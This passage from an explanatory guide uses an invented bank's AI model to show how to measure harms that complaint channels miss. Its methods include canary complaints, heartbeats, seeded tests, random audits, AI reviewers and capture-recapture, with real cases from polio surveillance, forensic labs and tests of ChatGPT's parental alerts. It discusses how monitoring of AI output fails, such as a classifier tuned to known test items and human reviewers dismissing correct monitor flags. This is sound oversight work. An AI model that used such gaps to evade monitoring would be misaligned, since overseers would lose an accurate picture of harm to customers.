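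The label must not give the test complaint an easier route. If the bank exempts the test customer from its spam filter, the canary will arrive even when the filter is deleting real complaints. The bank also needs a canary for each important route, since a canary sent through the website will not detect a broken form in the app, and one in English will not detect a fault in the Polish form.

Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a similar check on Microsoft Copilot Studio, a product for building AI agents. Researchers created an agent, changed its settings in ways that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged, and searched the audit log after 24 hours. The log was missing four types of action, including removing an agent's login requirement and turning off one of its conversation logs.

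Datadog Security Labs reported the gaps in September 2025, and a retest in October found all four types of action in the log. A November retest found two of the four missing again. As of March 2026, those two still did not appear reliably, and Microsoft's engineers could not reproduce the problem. If the researchers had stopped testing after the repair, they would not have found that the gaps had returned.

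### Checks along the bank's channel

The bank needs several checks because each covers a different part of the channel. A canary complaint tests much of the channel, but when it fails to arrive, staff still have to find out where it stopped. The table shows one possible set of checks.

| Part of the channel | Check | Reason for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Output classifier | Summary of conversations checked, including zero flags; a fixed test phrase that it should always flag | The summary is missing, the counts do not match, or the test phrase passes without a flag |
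| Event log | Heartbeat; age of the newest conversation | The heartbeat stops or the newest conversation is too old |
| Feedback button | Canary complaint from the app and the website | The complaint does not reach the reviewers' queue in time |
| Ticket system | Match between complaint numbers sent and received | A number is missing |
| Reviewer | Age of the oldest unread complaint; match between complaints received and decisions | Complaints wait too long or disappear |

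The age of the oldest unread item is a better measure of whether reviewers are keeping up than the age of the newest. A canary can reach the queue in minutes while real complaints wait there for weeks. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes such a backlog at OpenAI, where a small group cannot keep up with the ChatGPT messages it has to review. The bank could measure its own review delay by occasionally leaving a canary in the queue for a reviewer to open in the normal order.

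### How often to check

The time between canaries limits how long a complete failure can go unnoticed. In the worst case, the form breaks just after a canary has passed through. The bank then has to wait for the next canary and for the time it allows that canary to arrive:

longest time unseen = interval between canaries + time allowed for arrival

The table applies this to the bank's app, through which customers send about 44 complaints a month, with two hours allowed for arrival.

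| Interval between canaries | Longest time unseen | App complaints lost by then, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3 hours | 0.2 |
| 1 day | 26 hours | 1.6 |
| 1 week | 7 days 2 hours | 10 |
| 30 days | 30 days 2 hours | 44 |

The bank would have to wait five days before a lack of app complaints was unusual enough on its own to investigate. A daily canary finds the same fault in about a day, or 14 hours on average if faults start at random times.

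Tighter time limits cause more false alarms. Suppose a canary takes 20 minutes to arrive on average and the delays follow an exponential distribution. With a one-hour limit, about 5% of canaries would be late even when nothing was wrong, so a daily canary would cause a false alarm about every 20 days. With a two-hour limit, the bank would have a false alarm about every 13 months, but it would notice a real fault an hour later.

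The same trade-off applies to heartbeats. Suppose the bank's event log sends one every five minutes, and 1% fail to arrive on time because of brief network problems.

| Alarm after | Longest time unseen | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 missed heartbeat | 5 minutes | About 3 a day |
| 2 missed in a row | 10 minutes | About 1 every 5 weeks |
| 3 missed in a row | 15 minutes | About 1 every 10 years |

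Staff who get three false alarms a day will soon ignore them, and waiting for three missed heartbeats before raising an alarm reduces that number. However, the third row of the table is too optimistic because the calculation assumes that delays are independent, and a network problem often delays many signals in a row. During a network fault in August 2025, for example, the monitoring company Datadog warned customers that delayed data could trigger false alerts (*Periodic network interruption communicating with multiple Azure regions*, 2025).

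Waiting for repeated failures works less well for canaries, because a fault may affect only some complaints. If the app's form lost 40% of complaints at random, a daily canary would first fail after two or three days on average, but two failures in a row would take about nine days. If the form lost only 5%, there would be a 21% chance that all 30 canaries in a month arrived. Count matching is better at finding such small losses because it uses every real complaint.

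### Keeping the watcher separate

A fault that stops the channel must not also stop the alarm. FirstEnergy's backup server failed because it took over the same stalled program as the main server. The program that waits for the bank's heartbeats and canaries should therefore share as little as possible with the channel it checks:

- **Power.** If both run in one building, a power cut stops the complaints and the alarm together.
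- **Network.** If both use the same connection, the alarm cannot get out when the connection fails.
- **Credentials.** If both use the same password or access key, its expiry disables both.
- **Code.** If both use the same faulty program to count complaints, both get the same wrong answer.

The alert about a missing heartbeat also needs to reach staff by a route separate from the channel being checked. Ironflow says ordinary alerts may fail to reach the workplace chat service Slack for several reasons, such as an expired link, a renamed channel or a network rule that blocks outgoing traffic. In its set-up, the outside service reports a missing heartbeat by email or text message rather than through Slack.

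A canary report should go through every step that a real complaint does. If it is sent from a staff account, it may keep arriving after customers' accounts have stopped working.

The outside service can fail too, so the bank can test it by stopping the heartbeat once a month and checking that the right people get a text. They should include whoever reads the incident count as well as the IT staff. At FirstEnergy, the automatic pages did not go to the people who were relying on the alarms.

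### Zero reporting in disease surveillance

Public health agencies use heartbeat checks in which people send the regular signal. To find polio, they look for acute flaccid paralysis, a sudden limp weakness in a child's limbs that polio and several other conditions can cause. Health facilities send a return every week or month, even if they have seen no cases. This practice, called zero reporting, lets the agency tell a clinic without cases from one that has stopped reporting. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Surveillance Indicators* require at least 80% of expected returns, including those that report zero, to arrive on time.

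A clinic can still write "0" without looking for cases. In its *Pacific Hospital-Based Active Surveillance System (HBAS)* (2023), WHO instructs hospital staff in the Pacific to ask key clinicians about cases and review patient and laboratory registers when completing the monthly form. The polio programme also sends surveillance staff to health facilities to look for cases, which Wassilak, Williams and colleagues (2017) call critical for sensitive and timely detection.

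The programme also guards against careless zeros by counting cases of paralysis from causes other than polio, which occur even where polio has disappeared. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative expects a working system to find at least one such case a year for every 100,000 children under 15. In a province with 500,000 children, a working system should find at least five cases a year, and the chance of it finding none is less than 1%. The test is much weaker in a district with 50,000 children, where a working system would find an average of half a case a year and none in about 61% of years.

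Zero reporting is hardest to keep up when the disease is rare, because staff file the same empty form for years. WHO's *Safeguarding Mongolia's polio-free future* describes a review that found only limited use of weekly zero reporting in several places. The reviewers also asked whether surveillance was still sensitive enough in areas that had reported no cases for several years.

The bank could ask each call-centre team to report each week how many calls it took and how many complaints about the assistant it recorded, even if there were none. It could also track a harmless complaint that never goes away, such as that the assistant's answers are too long. If a team that normally records ten of these a week suddenly records none, it has probably stopped recording complaints of all kinds.

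### What these checks cannot detect

A canary that arrives shows that a complaint can get through the channel once someone submits it. But 1,889 of the bank's 2,000 harmful answers never lead to a complaint, and a program that files a daily test complaint skips the obstacles that stop those customers. If the bank moved the form four menus deep, the test complaints would still arrive even though many customers would give up before finding the form.

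The checks also miss suppression by staff. If call-centre managers settle 44 complaints by phone and never log them, the heartbeat continues, every canary arrives, and the counts match at every later step. A weekly return would not help if the same managers filled it in. None of the checks would detect a new €20 reporting threshold either, because the software would be working as intended.

A fixed test phrase shows that the output classifier is running and can send a flag, but not that it can recognise a wrong fee. To learn what share of wrong fees the classifier catches, the bank would have to plant realistic examples and count the flags.

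## How can seeded tests measure what a channel catches?

In a *seeded test*, testers plant a known number of cases among real ones and count how many the channel finds. With enough planted complaints ("seeds"), they can estimate what share of real complaints arrive, whereas a canary check shows only whether a test complaint arrives at all.

Suppose staff outside the bank's review team submit 40 invented complaints each month among the real ones. In the first month the channel passes 90% of complaints, so about 36 of the 40 should reach the log. If the second month's 60 reports also came from 111 complaints, the channel passed 54%, and about 22 of the 40 should reach the log.

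Chance affects these results, so the bank needs a confidence interval, a range of pass rates that are reasonably compatible with what it found. The Wilson interval works well for small samples. If a share p of n planted complaints reach the log, the 95% interval is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Planted | Logged | Pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
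| 5 | 5 | 100% | 57–100% |
| 5 | 4 | 80% | 38–96% |
| 40 | 36 | 90% | 77–96% |
| 40 | 22 | 55% | 40–69% |
| 200 | 180 | 90% | 85–93% |

The intervals for 36 and 22 out of 40 don't overlap, so the bank could be confident that the channel had become worse. With only five seeds, it usually couldn't be. Exactly four of the five would arrive 33% of the time in the healthy channel and 20% in the weakened one, so that result would barely help tell them apart. Five seeds are still enough to detect a complete failure, because a channel that passes 90% of seeds would lose all five only once in 100,000 tests.

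The bank can also use the pass rate to estimate how many complaints customers submitted. If 22 of the 40 seeds arrived, the 60 logged reports represent about 60 / 0.55 = 109 complaints, or between 87 and 151 given the uncertainty in the pass rate. This estimate is consistent with the 111 of the month before. If 36 seeds had arrived, the estimate would be only 67, and the bank would have to find out why fewer customers had complained.

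The pattern of missing seeds can help locate the fault. Suppose the bank sends 16 seeds through the app and 24 through the website, the same split as its real complaints. If the app's form is broken, none of the app seeds will arrive, but about 22 of the website seeds will. Test callers can find out whether call-centre managers are settling complaints without logging them, a fault that a canary check misses. If reviewers reject every seed with a loss under €20, the reporting threshold has probably changed.

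Smaller changes take many more seeds to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 80%, the bank would need about 200 seeds in each month, more than its 111 real complaints.

### Error seeding in software

Programmers have used planted errors to estimate how many faults remain in a program. Harlan Mills proposed the method at IBM in 1972, according to QATestLab's *Estimation of Number of Errors. Mills Model. Part I*. Someone plants S faults in the program. Testers then find s of these, along with n real faults. If they found the same share of the real faults as of the planted ones, the total number of real faults, N, follows:

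s / S = n / N, so N = n × S / s

For example, if testers find 15 of 20 planted faults and 30 real ones, they have found 75% of the planted faults. The estimated total of real faults is 30 / 0.75 = 40, so an estimated 10 remain unfound.

QATestLab's *Estimation of Number of Errors in the Program. Mills Model. Part II* covers programs that may have no real faults. If testers find all 9 planted faults and no real one, the method gives 90% confidence that the program has no real faults. With 19 planted faults, the confidence rises to 95%. If the program had one real fault as well as the 19 planted ones, and all 20 were equally easy to find, testers would have a 1 in 20 chance of finding the real one last, after every planted fault.

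Both calculations depend on planted and real faults being equally easy to find, which QATestLab calls the method's weak point. Suppose a program has 100 real faults, and testers find 75% of the planted ones but only 30% of the real ones because the planted ones are obvious. They find 30 real faults, assume these are 75% of the total, and estimate that 10 remain, when 70 do. Planting more faults of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

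### Fake threats in airport baggage

Tests of airport security staff have the same problem with realism. Many airports use software that adds stored X-ray images of weapons and bombs to the images of passengers' bags, then records whether the screener reports the threat. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners whose hit rate is too low, and those screeners must pass a test before they return to screening.

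*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) studied a European airport where screeners caught 88% of the fake threats that software added to X-ray images. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of the images, a sample that deliberately included extra missed threats. After correction for this, 34% of images had a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed a threat where nobody would hide one, such as a gun on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images with a threat added to loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a threat added to a bag.

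A third of the seeded images looked unrealistic. Even if screeners caught all of those, they would still have caught about 82% of the realistic ones. The unrealistic images could therefore have raised the overall hit rate by at most about six percentage points, which is a fairly small error given how many there were.

Planting threats also changes how screeners work. People miss more threats when threats are rare, and one purpose of the fake images is to make threats appear more often. The 88% is therefore the hit rate of screeners who regularly see planted threats and learn whether they caught them. It might fall if the airport stopped using the images. Similarly, the bank's reviewers may become more careful once test complaints begin, so the first month of testing could overstate how much the channel caught during the period covered by the earlier log.

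### Blind samples in forensic laboratories

Forensic laboratories usually test their analysts openly. *Blind testing in firearms* explains that analysts may behave differently when they know they are being tested, which can make them look more accurate than they are in routine work. In a 1977 US study, laboratories received both announced tests and samples disguised as ordinary cases. They missed more true matches and reported more false ones with the disguised samples.

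*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a programme of such tests at the Houston Forensic Science Center. A quality team separate from the laboratory sections invents cases and submits them through the police property room. Between September 2015 and December 2018 it submitted 973 samples. Analysts completed 901 in that period, all satisfactorily, and recognised 51 as tests.

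Examiners recognised tests by small details. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality team began to write with the other hand. Several blood samples had consecutive case numbers and were in the same batch. One examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection, and another noticed fingerprints on parts of a crowbar that people don't normally hold. The team made later samples more realistic by using drugs and guns that the police were about to destroy.

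Analysts could have recognised some tests without saying so, which would make the results look better than they should. To encourage analysts to report tests they recognise, the laboratory gives a coffee-shop gift card to anyone who correctly identifies one and explains how. It charges one dollar for a wrong guess. The 51 recognised samples are about 6% of the total, too few to distort an overall pass rate much.

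The tests were most useful for finding faults in procedures. In one case, a ticked box on the police form requested fingerprint work, but a supervisor and an analyst both missed it. They went ahead with the drug analysis, which made the fingerprint work impossible. The laboratory then added a third check of the box. An announced test of the drug analysis alone would not have exposed this error, because it happened before the analysis began.

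By 2018 the laboratory aimed to submit tests equal to 5% of each section's monthly casework. At that rate the bank would plant about six complaints a month and take seven months to reach 40. It could plant a few each month and add more when the number of logged entries falls unexpectedly. If it planted all 40 in one month, about one complaint in four would be a test, and reviewers would be more likely to notice the tests.

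### Undercover complaints

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested a reporting channel with 10 invented complaints. For *Department Of Labor* (2009), its investigators posed as workers and complained about matters such as unpaid overtime to the agency that enforces US wage law. Other investigators posed as the employers, so no real business came under suspicion.

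Five of the 10 complaints never entered the agency's database. Staff did not investigate three of them, and they investigated the other two without recording the work. With 10 seeds, the 95% interval for the share recorded is 24% to 76%, which is too wide to estimate how many real complaints were missing. But the agency's policy was to record every reasonable complaint, and even 76% is far short of that.

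GAO also drew random samples from the agency's database, but then learned from interviews that many cases settled by phone had never been entered. One region, which handled 57% of the recorded phone settlements, had a policy of leaving out unsuccessful attempts. A sample of recorded cases can't include the missing ones, however large it is. The undercover complaints could reveal missing cases because GAO had its own list of the complaints it had submitted.

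The calls also showed how staff discouraged people before they had filed a complaint. Of 115 calls to the agency's offices, 87 went to voicemail, and one invented worker left seven messages without getting a reply. Some staff encouraged callers to resolve the problem themselves. A test complaint that starts with an online form would miss these obstacles.

### Tests of social media reporting

Several organisations have tested how platforms respond to reports of harmful posts. For *Rights without reach* (2025), the German organisation HateAid reported 301 posts to Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X between April 2024 and July 2025. Lawyers had judged each post highly likely to be illegal. The platforms removed 44% after a simple report in 2024 and 47% in 2025.

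These removal rates don't measure how many reports the platforms received and read, since a moderator may have read a report and disagreed with the lawyers. Getting no decision is a better sign that a report got lost, although a platform can also read a report and not send a decision. HateAid received no decision from YouTube on 48% of its reports in 2024 and 34% in 2025. YouTube had acknowledged all of them, so any that got lost were lost after YouTube received them.

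A second test found a much lower reply rate at YouTube. The International Network Against Cyber Hate coordinated reports of more than 2,000 cases of hate speech in November and December 2025. According to its *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026), YouTube replied to 26% of reports from ordinary users. The two tests covered different posts, countries and months, and did not always use the same reporting option, so neither figure describes YouTube's channel as a whole.

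Some of INACH's member organisations also reported posts through special channels for trusted partners. Instagram removed 39% of what they reported as ordinary users but only 17% of what they reported as trusted partners. The posts in the two groups may have differed, but the gap is a reason not to assume that results from a trusted-partner channel also hold for ordinary users. Results also varied by language. The platforms removed no text or video in Maltese, even when the reporters supplied translations.

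An experiment on X avoided the problem of different posts by changing only the reporting route. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, uploaded 50 AI-generated nude images and posed as the people in them. They reported 25 images as copyright violations and 25 under X's own policy on non-consensual nudity. Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*, reports that X removed all the images in the copyright group within 25 hours and none of the others during the three-week study. With 25 seeds in each group, the intervals for the removal rates are 87–100% and 0–13%, so a fairly small test could show a very large difference. Because the people in the images did not exist, the researchers could study the channel without using pictures of real victims.

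### Tests of AI products

Outsiders have run similar tests on ChatGPT. In September 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) posed as a 13-year-old girl in Ireland and used OpenAI's reporting form for EU users to report 20 harmful answers about self-harm and eating disorders. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* records only one reply in two weeks, and it did not identify which report it concerned.

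This is strong evidence of poor service for the person reporting, but it doesn't give a capture rate. OpenAI may have logged and read all 20 reports without answering. All 20 came from one account and concerned answers from two conversations, so OpenAI could have treated them as a single case.

In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the US non-profit Common Sense Media, published *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which reports a test of the alerts that ChatGPT sends to parents when a teenager may be in danger. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and received no alerts. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, writes that some of these conversations lasted an hour.

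Tech Times' *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports two alerts in total, which presumably came from other accounts. Accounts are a better unit than prompts for measuring the capture rate, because a conversation contains many prompts and a parent needs only one alert about it. Two alerts in 450 prompts is a rate of 0.4%, while no alerts on 12 accounts gives an interval of 0% to 24%. Even 24% is very low for explicit statements about suicide. OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. If the alerts work differently on new accounts, the result may not apply to families who have used the feature for months.

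An outside tester also can't see where an alert was lost. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a related feature for adults, in which automated systems and trained reviewers assess a conversation before a notification goes out. If parental alerts work the same way, the software may have missed the testers' conversations, a reviewer may have dismissed them, or the alert may have failed to send. OpenAI could run the same test and follow each case through every step.

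### Replaying wrong answers to the classifier

The bank needs two seeded tests, because its output classifier and its human reviewers fail in different ways. To test the classifier, the bank can replay answers that staff have already confirmed as harmful and count how many the classifier flags. The replay should use the live classifier with its current settings, but no customer should see the answers. The bank should remove customers' names and account details before the replay.

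This test takes little work because no person has to read the seeds. With 1,000 different answers and a flag rate of 90%, the interval would be 88% to 92%. The answers have to be different because 1,000 slight rewordings of 10 wrong fees would test little more than 10 cases.

Where the bank gets its seeds also affects the result. If it takes them from past flags, the classifier has already caught every one, and the test will show a catch rate near 100%. Seeds from complaints are better, but they overrepresent errors that customers can easily notice. The bank could add less obvious errors by having staff compare a random sample of past answers with the price list.

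The bank should report the flag rate separately for each kind and severity of harm. Suppose half the seeds are abusive answers and half are wrong fees, and the classifier flags 96% of the first group and 4% of the second. The overall flag rate is 50%, but if nearly all the bank's real harm comes from wrong fees, the classifier misses most of it.

The test should also include correct answers, because a classifier that flagged everything would catch every seed. The bank should keep some seeds hidden from the engineers who adjust the classifier. Otherwise they may tune it to recognise those particular answers, and its score will improve more than its performance on new answers.

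### Sending test complaints to reviewers

To test the reviewers, the bank can have staff from another department write complaints and submit them through the ordinary app, website and phone line. These complaints must look like any other, unlike labelled canaries. Only one or two people outside the review team should hold the list of test complaints.

Seeded complaints need to resemble real ones, which are often short, angry or vague, and sometimes leave out the date or the amount. A tester who knows exactly what went wrong will tend to write a clearer complaint than a customer would. The bank can use old complaints as models, with new names and details. The assistant's transcript must also match the complaint, or a reviewer who checks it will notice that something is wrong. Staff can produce the transcript in a test account, so no real customer receives a wrong answer.

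The bank should choose the dates and times of the tests at random, including evenings and weekends if customers complain then. If all the tests arrive on the first Monday of the month, reviewers will learn to expect them, and the bank won't find out what happens when the team is short-staffed.

The seeded complaints should cover small and large losses and each main language. If the bank plants more complaints in a less common language to get a clearer result, it has to correct for this when calculating the average. The table shows an invented example.

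| Language | Share of real complaints | Planted | Logged | Pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 75% | 20 | 19 | 95% | 76–99% |
| Polish | 25% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 30–70% |

The log contains 29 of the 40 seeds, or 73%. But three-quarters of real complaints are in English, so the estimated pass rate for real complaints is 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 50% = 84%. The 50% pass rate for Polish seeds would justify an investigation even if the average looked acceptable.

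A few complaints that reviewers should reject, such as one about a branch's opening hours, would show whether they are simply accepting everything.

As with canaries, the incident count must leave out the test complaints, so the person who holds the list should remove them before anyone reports the total. That person should also keep them out of the data used to train the assistant or the classifier. CCDH took a similar precaution by turning off the setting that lets OpenAI train on a user's conversations.

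**Protecting customers and staff.** Test complaints take reviewers' time away from real ones. At 10 minutes each, 40 a month would take nearly seven hours, so the bank should pause the test if real complaints start to wait longer. It should also reveal each test once the reviewer's decision is logged, before anyone pays a refund or starts an investigation. The bank should invent any employee names used in test complaints.

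Reviewers should know that the programme exists, but not which complaints are seeded. The bank shouldn't use the results to rank reviewers. If eight reviewers share 40 seeded complaints, each gets about five, and a reviewer who handles four correctly could have a true success rate from 38% to 96%. A reviewer who expects punishment for missing a seeded complaint may also accept doubtful ones, which would raise the count without any increase in harm.

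### The stage that cannot be seeded

No seeded test can measure whether real customers complain when they are harmed, because a tester already knows that the answer is wrong and has instructions to report it. The bank could plant wrong fees in real customers' conversations and see who complained, but that would cause the harm it wants to prevent.

Studies of reporting forms come closer to this decision. In *Mapping the Burden*, Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026) worked through the forms that seven online platforms offer to victims of non-consensual intimate images, and found them onerous and unclear. This method identifies obstacles but can't count the people who give up because of them. HateAid cites a user study by das NETTZ in which participants abandoned 27% of the reports they began through platforms' forms for illegal content. Many said they felt overwhelmed by the choices or did not know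 how to continue.

The bank could run a similar study by asking volunteers to report a wrong fee and recording how many finish the form. But the volunteers would open the form because the bank asked them to, and most customers wouldn't have that reason.

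## How can an independent count show what was missed?

An *independent count* is a second measurement of the same harm that does not depend on the reporting channel. The invented bank can search its stored conversations for the harm itself, much as reviewers searched US patients' records for injuries that hospital staff had not reported. This can help show whether harmed customers complain, which planted cases cannot. The bank can also search conversations from past months, whereas a seeded test measures the channel only on the day of the test.

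### Random audits

In a random audit, staff draw conversations at random from the whole month, check each answer against the price list and the bank's rules, and count the conversations with harmful answers. If they find 20 in 10,000 conversations, the estimated harm rate is 0.2%, whether or not any customer complained.

Measuring harm this rare requires a large sample. A sample of 1,000 conversations would contain two harmful answers on average in the first month, and 1.2 in the second if the assistant had become safer. It would contain none 14% of the time in the first month and 30% of the time in the second, so the two months would often look alike.

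To choose a sample size, the bank has to decide how often it will accept a wrong conclusion. With a test at the 5% level, it would see a change in 5% of comparisons where nothing had changed. With 80% power, it would detect a real change of the chosen size 80% of the time. If the harm rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of conversations needed in each month is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

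The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. For a fall from 0.2% to 0.12%:

n = 7.84 × (0.001996 + 0.001199) / 0.0008² ≈ 39,000

Auditors would find about 78 harmful answers in the first sample and 47 in the second. The table shows how many conversations the bank would need to sample to detect changes of different sizes, and how long reading them would take at two minutes each.

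| Harm rate falls from 0.2% to | Conversations per month | Reading time per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 176,000 | 5,900 hours |
| 0.12% | 39,000 | 1,300 hours |
| 0.10% | 23,500 | 780 hours |
| 0.05% | 8,700 | 290 hours |

The bank would need about eight people reading full time to detect the fall to 0.12%. It can reduce the work by reading mostly the conversations where harm is most likely. Suppose 20% of conversations concern fees and contain 90% of the harmful answers. The harm rate among them is then 0.9%, and a 40% fall would take it to 0.54%. The bank could detect that by reading about 8,700 fee conversations a month. It would still need to read some conversations on other subjects, because a new kind of harm could appear there.

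Auditors who expect an improvement may judge the second month more leniently. The bank can prevent this by mixing conversations from both months and hiding the dates. Auditors also see only the answer, not what the customer did next, so a wrong fee in a transcript may be a near miss. To use the log's definition of an incident, the bank would have to check the customer's account for a loss.

### Using AI reviewers

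A language model can read all 1,000,000 conversations alongside the price list and mark the ones that seem harmful. But when harm is rare, even a low false-alarm rate produces more false marks than correct ones. Suppose the model catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly marks 1% of harmless conversations.

| | First month | Second month, safer assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 2,000 | 1,200 |
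| Harmful answers marked | 1,800 | 1,080 |
| Harmless conversations marked | 9,980 | 9,988 |
| All marks | 11,780 | 11,068 |

Harm fell by 40%, but the number of marks fell by only 6%. A manager who charted the marks would conclude that almost nothing had changed.

If the bank knows both of the reviewer's error rates, it can correct the total with a formula:

harm rate = (share marked − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

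For the first month, this gives (1.178% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.2%, which is right. But the estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the bank believed that rate was 1.1%, it would estimate the harm rate at 0.09%, and if it believed 0.9%, it would get 0.31%. To measure the false-alarm rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, staff would have to check about 38,000 harmless conversations, nearly as many as in the audit that the AI reviewer was supposed to replace.

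Having people check only a sample of the marked conversations takes much less work. If they read 1,000 of the 11,780, they will find about 153 (15.3%) that are really harmful. The full set therefore contains about 1,800 harmful answers, with a 95% interval of about 1,560 to 2,080. In the safer second month, they would find about 98 in 1,000. The difference is 3.7 standard errors, so the bank could detect the improvement by having people read 2,000 conversations over the two months instead of 78,000.

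This comparison works only if the AI reviewer catches the same share of harm in both months. If the bank changes the reviewer's model or instructions, it should run the new version on the earlier month too. The reviewer also has to be separate from the output classifier that feeds the incident log, since a single program would miss the same harm in both counts.

The harmful answers that the AI reviewer fails to mark are harder to count. There are about 200 among 988,220 unmarked conversations, or one in 4,900. If staff read 1,000 unmarked conversations and find nothing harmful, there could still be nearly 3,000 harmful answers among the rest. Staff can estimate the AI reviewer's catch rate with less work by replaying known wrong answers to it. If it catches 90% of them, the 1,800 confirmed harmful answers imply a total of about 2,000, provided that the replayed answers are as hard to recognise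 as the ones being counted.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a review of the tasks used to train the company's models. Automated monitors had flagged some faulty tasks, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Because 85% of the marks are false, the bank's staff could easily start dismissing correct ones too. A second person could recheck some of the dismissed cases without knowing the first decision.

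### Capture–recapture

The bank can also estimate the total from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Biologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose complaints identify 100 of the bank's harmful answers, automated flags identify 400, and 20 appear on both lists. The flags found 20 of the 100 answers that customers complained about, or 20%. If they also found 20% of all harmful answers, then 400 is 20% of the total:

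total = complaints × flags / overlap = 100 × 400 / 20 = 2,000

Together the lists contain 480 different harmful answers, so an estimated 1,520 are on neither. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on only 20 shared cases. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 1,200 to 2,600.

The same calculation can help explain a fall to 60 complaints:

| | Complaints | Flags | On both lists | Estimated total |
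|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 100 | 400 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Safer assistant | 60 | 240 | 12 | 1,200 |
| Weaker complaint channel | 60 | 400 | 12 | 2,000 |
| Both channels weaker | 60 | 240 | 7 | About 2,060 |

If only the complaint channel fails, the failure is easy to recognise because the flags hold steady. If both lists shrink, only the overlap between them can distinguish a safer assistant from two weaker channels. The difference between an overlap of 12 and one of 7 is well within ordinary variation, so the bank would need several months of data or another method to tell which had happened.

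The method assumes that an answer on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This assumption fails when both sources tend to catch the same kinds of answers. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 harmful answers are obviously wrong and 1,600 are subtly wrong. Customers complain about 15% of the obvious ones, and the classifier flags 60% of them. For the subtle ones, the rates are 2.5% and 10%.

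| | Harmful answers | Complaints | Flags | On both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 400 | 60 | 240 | 36 | 400 |
| Subtle | 1,600 | 40 | 160 | 4 | 1,600 |
| Combined | 2,000 | 100 | 400 | 40 | 1,000 |

The lists are as long as before, but the overlap has doubled and the combined estimate is only half the true total. Estimating each group separately gives the correct total, but the bank has to know what makes an answer easy to catch and have enough cases in each group. Only four subtle cases appear on both lists, so the estimate of 1,600 could be far off.

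The estimate will instead be too high if the two sources tend to pick up different kinds of cases. If customers mostly complain about wrong fees and the classifier mostly flags abusive language, few answers will be on both lists. Poor matching also raises the estimate, which would go from 2,000 to 2,667 if staff failed to recognise 5 of the 20 shared cases. False flags inflate it too, so the bank has to remove them first.

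A third list, such as staff reports, lets an analyst estimate how strongly pairs of lists are linked. The analyst still has to assume something about how all three are linked, and cannot count a kind of harm that no list ever records, however many lists there are.

The Swedish study of insecure jobs used capture–recapture to estimate that 22.6% of injuries to those workers went unreported. It matched the national register of occupational injuries with the records of an insurance company that pays injured workers. Underreporting was lower for more severe injuries, which suggests that severe cases were more likely to appear on both lists. The study reduced this problem by making separate estimates by severity. But a worker who knows how to file one kind of claim probably also knows how to file the other, which makes the overlap too large, so the true share of unreported injuries may be higher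 than estimated.

### Asking people directly

Governments use population surveys to find crime that is missing from police records. Interviewers for the US National Crime Victimization Survey ask people in a large sample of households about crimes in the previous six months and whether the police learned of them. In recent years, victims have said that the police learned of fewer than half of violent crimes. The survey omits murders, because the victims cannot be interviewed, and crimes against businesses.

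A survey can also help explain a change in the official count. In 2014, inspectors estimated that police in England and Wales had failed to record about 19% of the crimes that people reported to them. Forces then recorded crimes more carefully, and the official count of violent crimes rose sharply. The national crime survey showed no comparable rise, which suggested that most of the increase came from better recording.

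The bank could ask a random sample of customers whether the assistant had cost them money that month and whether they had complained. In the first month, about 300 customers noticed a loss and attributed it to the assistant, and 111 of them complained. If 200,000 customers used the assistant and 20,000 answered the survey, the respondents would include about 30 of these 300, of whom about 11 would have complained. The estimated complaint rate would be 37%, with a 95% interval of 22% to 54%. Even with 20,000 responses, the bank could detect only a large change in customers' willingness to complain.

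The survey would also produce false alarms. If only 0.5% of respondents wrongly blamed the assistant for a charge, the survey would contain about 100 mistaken cases and 30 real ones. Unlike the people who run crime surveys, the bank can check most responses against its transcripts. But it cannot use a survey to find the assistant's other 1,700 harmful answers, because the victims either never noticed a loss or blamed something else. People who lost money may also be more willing to fill in the survey, which would make harm seem more common than it is.

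### A background rate that should not fall

Polio surveillance uses a different kind of independent check, the count of paralysis cases that turn out not to be polio. The usual target is at least one such case a year for every 100,000 children under 15, or at least two in areas where polio still circulates.

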